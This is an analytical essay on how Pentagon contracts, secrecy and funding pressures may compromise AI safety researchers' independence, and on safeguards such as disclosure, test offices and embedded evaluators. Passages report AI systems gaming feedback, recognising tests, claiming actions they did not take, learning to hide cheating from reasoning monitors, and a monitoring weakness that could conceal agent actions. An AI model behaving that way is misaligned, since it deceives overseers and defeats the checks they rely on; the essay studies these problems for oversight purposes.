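Suppose an AI company earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and $5 billion a year from other businesses. Before 2026, its managers might have expected to lose the $100 million if they refused the Pentagon's terms. Now they also have to consider a designation. If they think refusing carries a 40 percent chance of a designation, and that a designation would drive away 5 percent of their other business, their expected loss doubles to $200 million. If they expect the courts to step in quickly and put the chance of lasting damage at 10 percent, the expected loss is $125 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why the outcome of Anthropic's lawsuits matters to companies not involved in them.

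On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for AI on its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Some of them may have signed because they feared being designated as Anthropic was. Turner had warned Google's lawyers that if the designation stood, the government could threaten Google in the same way in every later negotiation. But a company might also sign because it wants the revenue or believes in the work. OpenAI was negotiating its own agreement before the Pentagon carried out its threat against Anthropic, and Altman afterwards urged the government to drop the designation.

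The refusal also brought Anthropic some benefits. Its chatbot rose to first place in Apple's App Store, and Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left to join the company. A firm that sold only to the military would not have had these benefits.

Managers who want the Pentagon's business may also have come to see critics on their staff as a commercial risk, even if no official ever asks them to silence those critics. Some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. According to a New York Times article that Turner quotes, their concern grew when several top Google researchers signed the brief supporting Anthropic.

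### Who objected, and who worked on safety?

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and some OpenAI employees publicly criticized it within days. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he did not think the deal was "worth it". Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety, wanted independent legal counsel to analyze language that Altman had just added to the contract. She then shared legal analyses from both sides, including one that called the new terms "weasel language". She acted much as an independent evaluator should by asking for a review from someone whom neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon controlled.

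The added language concerned surveillance, and the part that Altman posted did not mention autonomous weapons. OpenAI made the change after employees, activists and outside lawyers complained, so nobody can say how much the employees influenced it. McLaughlin also wrote that he was proud to work at a company where people could speak their minds. He may well have meant it, but employees who want to keep their jobs also have a reason to praise their employer.

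Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March. She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation. Her job was in robotics, though journalists have sometimes listed her with safety researchers who left AI companies.

In April, about 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. René Mayrhofer, a director for Android security, resigned the same month and objected to the "any lawful purpose" terms in his farewell letter, according to Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

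More people left in October. Kahawatungu's *Google staff resign in backlash over its AI contracts with military* reproduces a BBC report based on interviews with several people who had resigned from DeepMind or were about to. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its technology and little ability to see them. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, objected to the company's work with the American and Israeli militaries. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, published by HR NEWS, reports that she had spent three years applying AI to electrical grids.

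| Person | Job | What they did | Worked on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI safety staff | Asked for independent legal analysis | Yes |
| Alex Turner | DeepMind research scientist | Campaigned inside Google, then resigned | Yes |
| Aidan McLaughlin | OpenAI research scientist | Criticized the deal publicly | Unclear |
| Max Schwarzer | OpenAI vice president of research | Left for Anthropic, praising its values | Unclear |
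| Andreas Kirsch | DeepMind researcher | Resigned over oversight of military AI | Unclear |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI robotics hardware lead | Resigned over the deal | No |
| René Mayrhofer | Google director for Android security | Resigned, citing the deal among other reasons | No |
| Sofia Liguori | DeepMind engineer, electrical grids | Resigned over military work | No |

Only two of the eight clearly worked on AI safety. None is known to have tested models for the Pentagon or held a security clearance. They worked for companies that sell to the Pentagon, so they had something to lose, but the drone researcher depends on the Pentagon far more directly. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of how an embedded researcher would behave if she found a fault.

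Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle forbids her to criticize Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues felt watched and feared retaliation. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. A safety researcher at such a company who also held a security clearance would have to satisfy both her employer and the government before publishing criticism.

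### How much does silence show?

Six hundred Google employees signed a letter against classified work, and Turner gave up his job. This open dissent is evidence that the Pentagon has not fully captured the people who work for its AI suppliers. It is much harder to learn anything from the people who did not sign.

Suppose that 30 percent of a company's safety researchers are captured. Over a year, a captured researcher has a 3 percent chance of publicly criticizing a defense deal, and any other researcher has a 10 percent chance, since many people keep their doubts private. If a researcher speaks out, the chance that she is captured drops from 30 to about 11 percent. If she stays silent, it rises only to about 32 percent. A silent researcher may agree with the deal, fear for her job, be arguing against it in private meetings or have no interest in the subject, and outsiders can't tell which.

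Turner thinks some silences are more revealing than that. He spent several months asking prominent scientists and executives to oppose the Pentagon's terms, and nearly all declined or did less than he hoped. By his account, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, agreed at a conference in February to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. An official of the association promised to poll its members. Russell called the Pentagon's threats an "extortion racket" on stage, but the association never polled its members or issued a statement.

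The day before Anthropic's deadline, the association told Turner that it could not act in time. But the lawsuit ran for weeks afterwards and Google did not sign for two months, so the deadline can't fully explain the association's inaction. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration played a part, although he can't know. The episode also supports the earlier observation that AI safety researchers have no professional body that can protect them. The association was founded as a unified voice for safe and ethical AI, but it did not speak up when a company faced punishment over autonomous weapons.

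Turner also rejects the argument that people concerned about safety should stay at a company to influence it from within. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract language and a review body, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never told Turner what they thought of it. Under the agreement Google signed, its models "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, wording that Turner considers unenforceable. He argues that if senior people's influence were as effective as they claim, the agreement would contain at least one binding limit.

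This is good evidence that influence failed in one important negotiation, but weaker evidence about influence in general. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and he learned of one senior person who had privately worked hard against the classified agreement. Even insisting on a binding limit might have failed, because Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He thinks Google should then have walked away.

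These protests were also about what the military may do with AI, not how well the AI works. A researcher who opposes autonomous weapons can still understate a fault in a system that summarizes footage, while one who supports every lawful use might report each fault accurately. The resignations don't show which of them would give the Pentagon the more accurate test report.

### Has the language of AI safety lowered the Pentagon's standards?

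The safety field could also serve the Pentagon's interests without anyone suppressing a finding, if its ideas made weak standards look respectable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this is happening. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which gets most of its money from philanthropic foundations.

They start from how engineers came to judge nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Experts could estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but in a democracy, society had to decide how many deaths were tolerable. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly equal to the risks people accept in ordinary life. Engineers could then reject any design that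 exceeded the limit.

Governments have agreed on no such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have filled the gap with their own judgments. They say these groups use warnings about a race with China and about AI that could threaten humanity's survival to justify deploying AI quickly in defense. A modest risk of a mistaken strike can then seem acceptable because the alternative is supposedly defeat or extinction.

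Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies have kept safety terms from traditional engineering while loosening their meaning. They call this "safety revisionism". In traditional engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings, and a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a set standard for a particular use. An AI company may test whether its model generally follows instructions and present the result as evidence of safety, without showing that the model is reliable enough for any specific military task.

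The drone researcher could make this mistake in good faith. She might call the system "well aligned" because it tries to summarize footage accurately and rarely resists correction. A commander could not learn from this whether 9 percent of the system's sensor reports are false, or whether 9 percent is too many. Khlaaf and Myers West would also reject the program office's reply that the system makes fewer mistakes than a tired analyst. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so average human performance is the wrong standard for a system that can get people killed. Their point about unpredictability is strong, but a commander choosing between the system and an analyst still needs to know which makes more errors.

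The argument is more convincing about vocabulary than about whether safety researchers lowered the Pentagon's standards. To show that they did, someone would have to find a system that the Pentagon approved under the new terms and would have rejected under the old ones. The January 2026 strategy, which appeared after the paper, uses the safety field's word "alignment" while accepting more risk. But the Pentagon under Hegseth wanted to move fast anyway, and might have written much the same sentence about "reliability". Safety researchers also don't all favor faster deployment, as Turner's resignation shows.

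Starr's principle that technologists should measure risks and elected bodies should decide which to accept also complicates the dispute over Anthropic's limits. By that principle, a company that forbids autonomous weapons by contract oversteps almost as much as one that declares them safe. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic deliberation to settle such questions, and the Pentagon's reading of the law would not meet that standard. Until Congress acts, however, either the company or the Pentagon will set the limits.

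### The case for working with the Pentagon

*Off Target*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a practical case for bringing safety research into defense work. It regards the Pentagon's urgency as appropriate and argues that this urgency increases the need for alignment research. As models become more capable, the Pentagon will want to give them more data and autonomy, and their usefulness will increasingly depend on whether it can trust them.

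Ordinary testing may miss the problem. The paper describes a robot arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched it through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. A more capable system might be even better at appearing to succeed. Newer models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested. On some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, which is essentially the same fault the drone system had.

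CNAS also points out that civilian AI methods may not suit the military. Companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces sometimes need a model that withholds secrets, deceives an enemy or helps plan an attack. Someone has to work out how to permit that without teaching the model to deceive its operators. A researcher who refuses all contact with defense institutions will have trouble studying this, because she won't know what they need the model to do.

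Without expert advice, officials could also make the problem worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes shows that a model intends to cheat. If the Pentagon rejected every model whose reasoning showed this, companies might train their models to hide such intentions. The models would then pass the Pentagon's checks but be harder to monitor. An official with no background in alignment could easily write that rule, thinking it was strict.

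Turner, who quit over a military contract, agrees with part of this. He thinks monitoring a model's written reasoning is one of the best ways to detect deception, and he worries that an isolated military data center will by default have nobody trained to do it. He hopes the armed forces will develop the expertise. They can hardly do so unless some safety researchers work with them, or at least train the people who will.

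CNAS received $6.6 million from defense companies between 2019 and 2023, the second-highest total in the Quincy Institute's count of think tank donations. Those companies gain when the Pentagon adopts new technology, and the paper treats rapid adoption as a settled goal without discussing whether some uses should wait. Readers can check the paper's technical claims against published experiments, however, so those claims don't depend on who funds CNAS. Many of the experiments come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which reported faults in their own products.

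### What nobody has measured

In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a survey of 160 AI professionals about working on Pentagon projects. Nearly 40 percent were neutral, 38 percent were positive and fewer than a quarter were negative. Cutting-edge research on complex problems attracted respondents most. The survey is now mostly of historical interest, since it predates the current contracts and the dispute over Anthropic. It also covered AI professionals in general instead of safety researchers.

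It does suggest that the Pentagon could recruit plenty of people who already had no objection to working with it. As with the weapons designers at Livermore, only a comparison over time could show whether the work changes their views, and nobody seems to have published one for AI safety researchers.

Such a study would not need access to secrets. Researchers about to start defense work could rate the seriousness of 20 invented faults in military AI systems, then rate a similar set two years later. Equally experienced colleagues who stayed in civilian work could do the same. If the defense group's average rating fell from 7 to 5 on a 10-point scale while the civilians' fell from 7 to 6.5, defense work could plausibly explain about 1.5 points of the drop. The defense group might still have learned something true about how operators catch such faults, so the study would also need some cases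 with known right answers.

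## Which safeguards preserve independence?

Nobody has measured how defense work changes safety researchers' judgment, so evidence on how to protect that judgment has to come from finance, medicine and weapons testing. That evidence is limited for most safeguards, and some of the evidence on disclosure, the most popular safeguard, is discouraging.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) observed. If the drone researcher's report names the program office as her sponsor, readers can treat it with more suspicion. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this idea and found that disclosure could leave people worse off.

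Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in full. It involved 147 Carnegie Mellon students and six jars that each held between $10 and $30 in coins. "Estimators" saw a jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer their guess was to its value. Before guessing, they read a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed too high. The adviser's report disclosed the second incentive to some estimators but not to others.

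| Average result (the jars held $18.16 on average) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, hidden | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

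Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when they knew that the estimator had been warned. Cain suggests that they may have raised their number because they expected the estimator to subtract something from it. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which he calls moral licensing. Warned estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4.

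The estimators who received a warning guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly the true figure, but their individual guesses were further off than those of estimators who received none. The accurate average was partly luck, because students tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice pushed their guesses back up. A second experiment, with 261 people and local houses that had sold for an average of about $190,000, mostly avoided this problem. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 when their incentive was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but the advice had again become more biased.

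Later work qualifies these results. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tried to explain when disclosure backfires in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), which implies that it doesn't always. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that experiments disagree, and that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm in some of them. Cain and Banker think disclosure does best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A researcher who has gradually adopted her sponsor's view isn't lying, so her readers would find it harder to know how much to discount her conclusions. Deck and Tracy added reputations to the coin-jar experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* and concluded that disclosure rules may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but the only cleared tester on a secret program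 has no competitors.

Students playing for a few dollars also have no professional reputation to protect, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to safety researchers. These experiments could not measure how disclosure can help someone compare many reports, even if it may do little for the reader of one. Cochrane's comparison of drug trials depended on disclosure of sponsors. A disclosure rule may also persuade an adviser to sell her shares so that she has nothing to disclose.

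### Removing the stake

An adviser who sells her shares or leaves a decision to someone else removes the conflict. US conflict-of-interest law already pushes officials with a financial stake to do one or the other. Under the law on weapons testing, as summarized by PolicyRisk, a website that republishes federal statutes, people who worked on a system for its contractor may not run its operational tests. A contractor that helped build the system generally can't advise on those tests without a written waiver, and an inspector general reviews the waivers. If the law covered the drone system, the company behind its AI model would probably need a waiver to advise on its tests.

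Recusal works only if someone equally competent can step in. Finding that person is a serious problem on a secret program where perhaps a dozen people are cleared to see the tests. Someone also has to insist on recusal, and no senior official at the American Psychological Association did in Russ Newman's case.

A cooling-off period makes a future job less tempting by delaying it. In the earlier example, calling the fault serious reduced the drone researcher's chance of getting a job worth 300 units by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 30. If she had to wait a year and valued the delayed job at 240, the loss would fall only to 24. A longer wait would protect her judgment better but would also discourage good people from taking posts like hers.

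The patent study gives good reason to worry about future employers' influence on officials, but it did not test whether a waiting period helps. GAO has mostly examined whether people know and follow the Pentagon's rules. In 2021 it recommended that the Pentagon consider making contractors confirm that their staff obey the newer lobbying limits, and the Pentagon began a rule change that September. Better compliance wouldn't show that officials had become stricter with companies that might hire them.

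None of these measures addresses shared identity. A researcher can sell her shares and promise never to work for the system's maker, and still think of the program staff as her team. Moving testers to a new program every year or two might weaken such ties, as the study of supermarket cashiers suggests, but testers who move that often may leave just as they start to understand the system.

### Money that a finding can't take away

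Fear of losing funds is easier to reduce. Several small funders protect a group better than one large one, as the earlier budget example showed, and savings give it time to replace a sponsor. Longer contracts also help because renewals are less frequent. The group in that example had to avoid trouble for six months around each renewal, which is half of a one-year contract but only a sixth of a three-year contract and a tenth of a five-year one.

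The contract also has to bar the sponsor from ending it over a finding. US government contracts normally let officials cancel for the government's convenience, and an official who disliked a report would be unlikely to give that as the reason. A group can ask for the money in advance or for a large cancellation payment. Program offices will often refuse, because they depend on yearly budgets and sometimes have good reason to stop a failing project.

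For an individual researcher, the best financial protection is probably a guaranteed job elsewhere, like the one Garwin had at IBM, though the evidence comes mainly from cases people remember. The protection also depends on how independent that employer is. A researcher on loan from an AI company that sells to the Pentagon would return to an employer with its own reasons to dislike her report.

### Publication terms

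A researcher should negotiate her right to publish before she starts work, because neither side knows yet what she will find. If she waits until she has found a fault in a sensor, for example, both sides will judge every clause by how it affects that finding. Officials who would never agree to publish it might well have agreed in advance to a rule that allowed it.

A useful rule would set a deadline for review and specify what happens if officials miss it. A missed deadline can't count as permission to release secrets, but it might give the researcher an automatic appeal to an office outside the program. The researcher could also ask reviewers to explain each cut in writing.

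She could also ask for an unclassified summary of every safety finding. Reviewers who would remove a description of the drone system's fault would have less reason to object to a yearly count, such as "testers reported nine serious faults in AI systems, and program offices fixed six before fielding them." An enemy could learn almost nothing from that sentence, but a member of Congress would know to ask about the other three faults. A program office that disliked the count could press testers to call fewer faults serious, so someone outside the office should define "serious."

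### A test director who reports to Congress

Congress has given the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation much of the independence that the drone researcher lacks. The office oversees tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create it in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

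PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the current statute. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can remove her, but must tell both houses of Congress why. She can speak to the defense secretary without anyone's approval, and she is independent of the officials who buy weapons. She can see any Pentagon record or data she considers necessary and send observers to tests.

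Every January the director sends an annual report to the secretary and Congress at the same time. The armed services may comment, but she sets their deadline and can issue the report without their comments if they miss it. If the report contains restricted information, Congress must also receive an unrestricted version. These are close to the publication terms a safety researcher would want. But the director can't stop the Pentagon from buying a weapon that tested badly, and the secretary requests her budget.

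On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, as Military Times reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had 126 authorized civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that no statute required, and he expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

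GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the effects. Staff took on more programs, some of them in fields they didn't know. For about two months, they had no access to test data that a nonprofit contractor managed, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. The office also lost its senior deputies, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's, so testers will have less backing when they disagree with generals.

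The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reported that the Army's new rifle was among the programs removed from oversight. Even with fewer programs to oversee, the office went from 2.1 programs per authorized civilian post before the cuts to 5.8 afterwards. By January 2026 it had 45 posts, according to GAO, or 3.8 programs per post.

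These averages may understate how much scrutiny new technology has lost. Military Times reported that the office closed a unit for emerging technologies, though it also set up units for cyber and space. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for new weapons. Staff told GAO they feared the services could use this route to avoid required tests. A program office that wants to field an AI system quickly would have a reason to choose the fast-track route.

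GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not confirm any such case. A year is a short time for such a case to appear, and people are less likely to notice one when there are fewer testers. There is also no public evidence that Hegseth cut the office because of something it had found.

Congress responded with a law that requires the secretary to request enough money for the director's duties. Congress also asked for a report on how the cuts had affected testing, but the report had not arrived by May 2026. In August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democratic critics of the cuts, wrote that the Pentagon was still not providing enough resources.

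On July 30, 2026, the office also took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine details from them into profiles of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). Readers now need a Pentagon access card (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, but anyone could have copied the old reports, and POGO has put an archive of them online, so the restriction will matter more for future reports.

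At her confirmation hearing, the director, Amy Henninger, promised that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". The law requires her office to give Congress an unrestricted version but doesn't require it to post that version online, so the public may have to rely on members of Congress to release it.

Hegseth could weaken the office without rewriting a finding or dismissing a director, because the statute protected what the director could write much better than it protected her staff. A safety team with a similar charter would therefore also need a minimum budget and staff set in law, and would still depend on Congress to enforce them.

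### Inspectors general and whistleblower law

A cleared researcher who can't publish can still report a fault to an inspector general, who investigates waste, abuse and misconduct within an agency and has cleared staff. The researcher's legal protection depends on who employs her.

| Her employer | What the law offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, as a civilian | The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids reprisals for reporting serious wrongdoing or danger, and she can take classified evidence to an inspector general | It does not cover the intelligence agencies |
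| A contractor or grantee | Section 4701 of Title 10 forbids her employer to punish her for telling Congress, GAO, an inspector general or certain others | It does not cover disclosures to the press or most intelligence work |
| An intelligence agency or its contractor | She can take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general | Appeals against reprisals mostly stay inside the executive branch |

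These laws cover fairly extreme problems, such as gross mismanagement, lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The sensor fault might not qualify. If the program office read her report and decided in good faith that the fault was minor, an investigator could treat the dispute as an ordinary disagreement between experts. A written error limit would help her too, because she could show that the office had broken its own rule.

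Section 4701 protects a contractor's employee mainly from her employer. If the program office lets the contract lapse and she loses her job for lack of work, she will have trouble proving a reprisal. The law forbids officials to revoke a clearance because of a lawful disclosure, but she would have to persuade other officials that the disclosure was the reason, and judges rarely review such decisions.

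Reporting through an inspector general can work even against a president. The 2019 complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine reached Congress that way. In April 2020 Trump dismissed the inspector general who had handled it. In January 2025 he dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but she did not reinstate them.

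An official channel matters more as the alternatives become riskier. In July 2026 Hegseth announced a task force to identify and prosecute people who leak sensitive information, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. A researcher should talk to a lawyer with a security clearance before she discloses anything outside her program, because a disclosure that is legal when made to one recipient can be a crime when made to another.

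### Keeping some researchers outside

The field could ensure that some safety researchers never need a clearance, rather than trying to make every cleared researcher fully independent. Researchers could divide the work much as Garwin and William Shurcliff did in the fight over the supersonic transport. Cleared researchers would test military systems, while uncleared researchers would test the public models those systems are built on and speak freely about what they found.

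Outsiders could also check whether insiders' standards were drifting. The Pentagon could have both groups rate the same invented faults every year, as in the study proposed earlier, and ask the insiders for an explanation if their ratings fell but the outsiders' did not.

A researcher can't easily work inside a defense institution and later criticize it from outside, because her secrecy agreements outlast her clearance, as Theodore Postol discovered. Young researchers should therefore think carefully before accepting a clearance for a short project. The field also has to keep enough researchers outside defense institutions. If defense posts pay twice as much and offer more interesting problems, the best critics may leave for them one by one, each for good reasons.

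Researchers outside defense institutions have their own weaknesses. They may study a public model that differs from the one the military uses, and insiders can't tell them so. Officials may ignore their findings because outsiders lack classified information. They also often need an AI company's permission to study its newest models closely, so researchers who are independent of the Pentagon may still depend on its suppliers.

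### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This arrangement gives evaluators better access without making them employees, so they can find faults in a model before the company sells it to anyone, including the Pentagon.

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. The companies worried about trade secrets, but information that would help a rival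 can also reveal a danger.

An earlier trial at OpenAI had given evaluators much less freedom. In July and August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

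By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at a lower level of access still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

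OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Evaluators can publish what they learn from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of what Altman had promised.

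Evaluators' funding also varies. Anthropic pays its evaluator Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Nonprofits would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no embedded evaluator should have other significant business with the company it assesses. But even a self-funded nonprofit depends on the company for access. The companies choose their evaluators and, since the arrangement is voluntary, can presumably dismiss them.

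Anthropic compared its plan to the way regulators place permanent examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because bank supervisors were Kwak's main example of cultural capture even though they had legal authority. An evaluator who spends years in the same offices as a company's safety team may come to see the company's problems as the team does. Short postings and a second group of evaluators who never enter the building could help.

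A government institute could carry out the examinations instead, so that companies don't choose their own examiners. But *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) noted criticism that such institutes' close relations with industry might affect their impartiality. These institutes also had no regulatory powers.

Embedded evaluators might not see how the military uses a model. Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data, and the Pentagon's classified networks are separate from Anthropic's. METR might discover that a model sometimes claims to have made checks that it hasn't, but someone with a clearance would still have to find out how often this happens in the drone system.

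### Which evidence is strongest?

| Pressure | Safeguard | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers don't know about a stake | Disclosure | Mixed: several experiments, in some of which it made advice worse |
| Shares or family interests | Sale or recusal | Clear logic, little direct testing |
| Hope of a job in industry | Cooling-off period | Weak: good evidence of the pressure, little on the remedy |
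| Fear of losing funds | Several funders, long commitments, a post to return to | Weak to moderate: histories of dissenters and simple arithmetic |
| Officials who delay or cut findings | Publication terms agreed in advance | Weak: few public examples in defense work |
| Superiors who control the tester | Independence in law | Moderate: a long-lived test office, then evidence of how cuts weakened it |
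| Reprisals | Inspectors general, whistleblower law | Weak: useful cases, but large gaps |
| Shared identity and status | Rotation, uncleared critics | Weak: historical cases and indirect experiments |
| A company's control over its models | Embedded evaluators | Too early to judge |

Researchers know a good deal about how sponsors and future employers can affect judgment, but much less about how to prevent it, and the best-tested remedies address other pressures.

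### A two-year offer

Suppose the Pentagon offers a university researcher a two-year cleared post testing AI systems. She could ask for these terms:

- Her university promises in writing to take her back at the same pay, in a job that needs no clearance.
- The Pentagon commits two years of salary at the start and pays it through the university.
- She reports to a test office, and the program office can't edit her findings.
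- The program office writes down acceptable error rates before testing begins.
- Reviewers answer within 30 days and explain every cut, and she can appeal to an office outside the program.
- The test office publishes an unclassified summary of serious findings every year.
- She owns no shares in companies whose systems she tests, and she agrees not to work for them for a year afterwards.

A federal program already lets universities lend staff to agencies for two years at a time, so the first two requests aren't outlandish. But the agency can normally end such a loan early, so she would have to negotiate the guaranteed salary separately.

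The earlier examples show roughly how much some of these terms might help. The drone researcher faced expected losses of 20 units from her contract, 20 from her clearance and 30 from her next job, so she spoke only if doing so was worth more than 70. Assume that the right to return reduces what she would lose with the post from 100 units to 40, and the value of the clearance from 500 to 200. Committed salary cuts the chance of losing the post from 20 to 10 percent. Published summaries let other employers see some of her good work, which offsets half of the loss from her next job.

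| Terms she gets | Post | Clearance | Next job | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Committed salary only | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Public summaries only | 20 | 20 | 15 | 55 |
| Right to return only | 8 | 8 | 30 | 46 |
| All three | 4 | 8 | 15 | 27 |

The numbers are invented, but the right to return would help in most versions of the example because it lowers two losses. She can also get it from her university without asking the Pentagon.

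With all three terms, she also needs less certainty to speak. If preventing the harm is worth 200 units to her, then at a total of 70 units she speaks only if she is more than 35 percent sure that the fault is real and serious. At 27 units, she speaks if she is more than 13.5 percent sure.

No contract would remove the remaining pressures. She would have to submit related writing for review for the rest of her life, and officials could still revoke her clearance. She would also spend two years among people who want the system to work. In the earlier example, six months with such colleagues reduced her confidence that the fault was real from 50 to 8 percent. At 8 percent, she would stay silent even on the best terms in the table. She could spend one day a week at her university and ask a cleared expert outside the program to read her results before she discusses them with the team. She could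 also write down on her first day the error rate at which she would object, and give that expert a copy.
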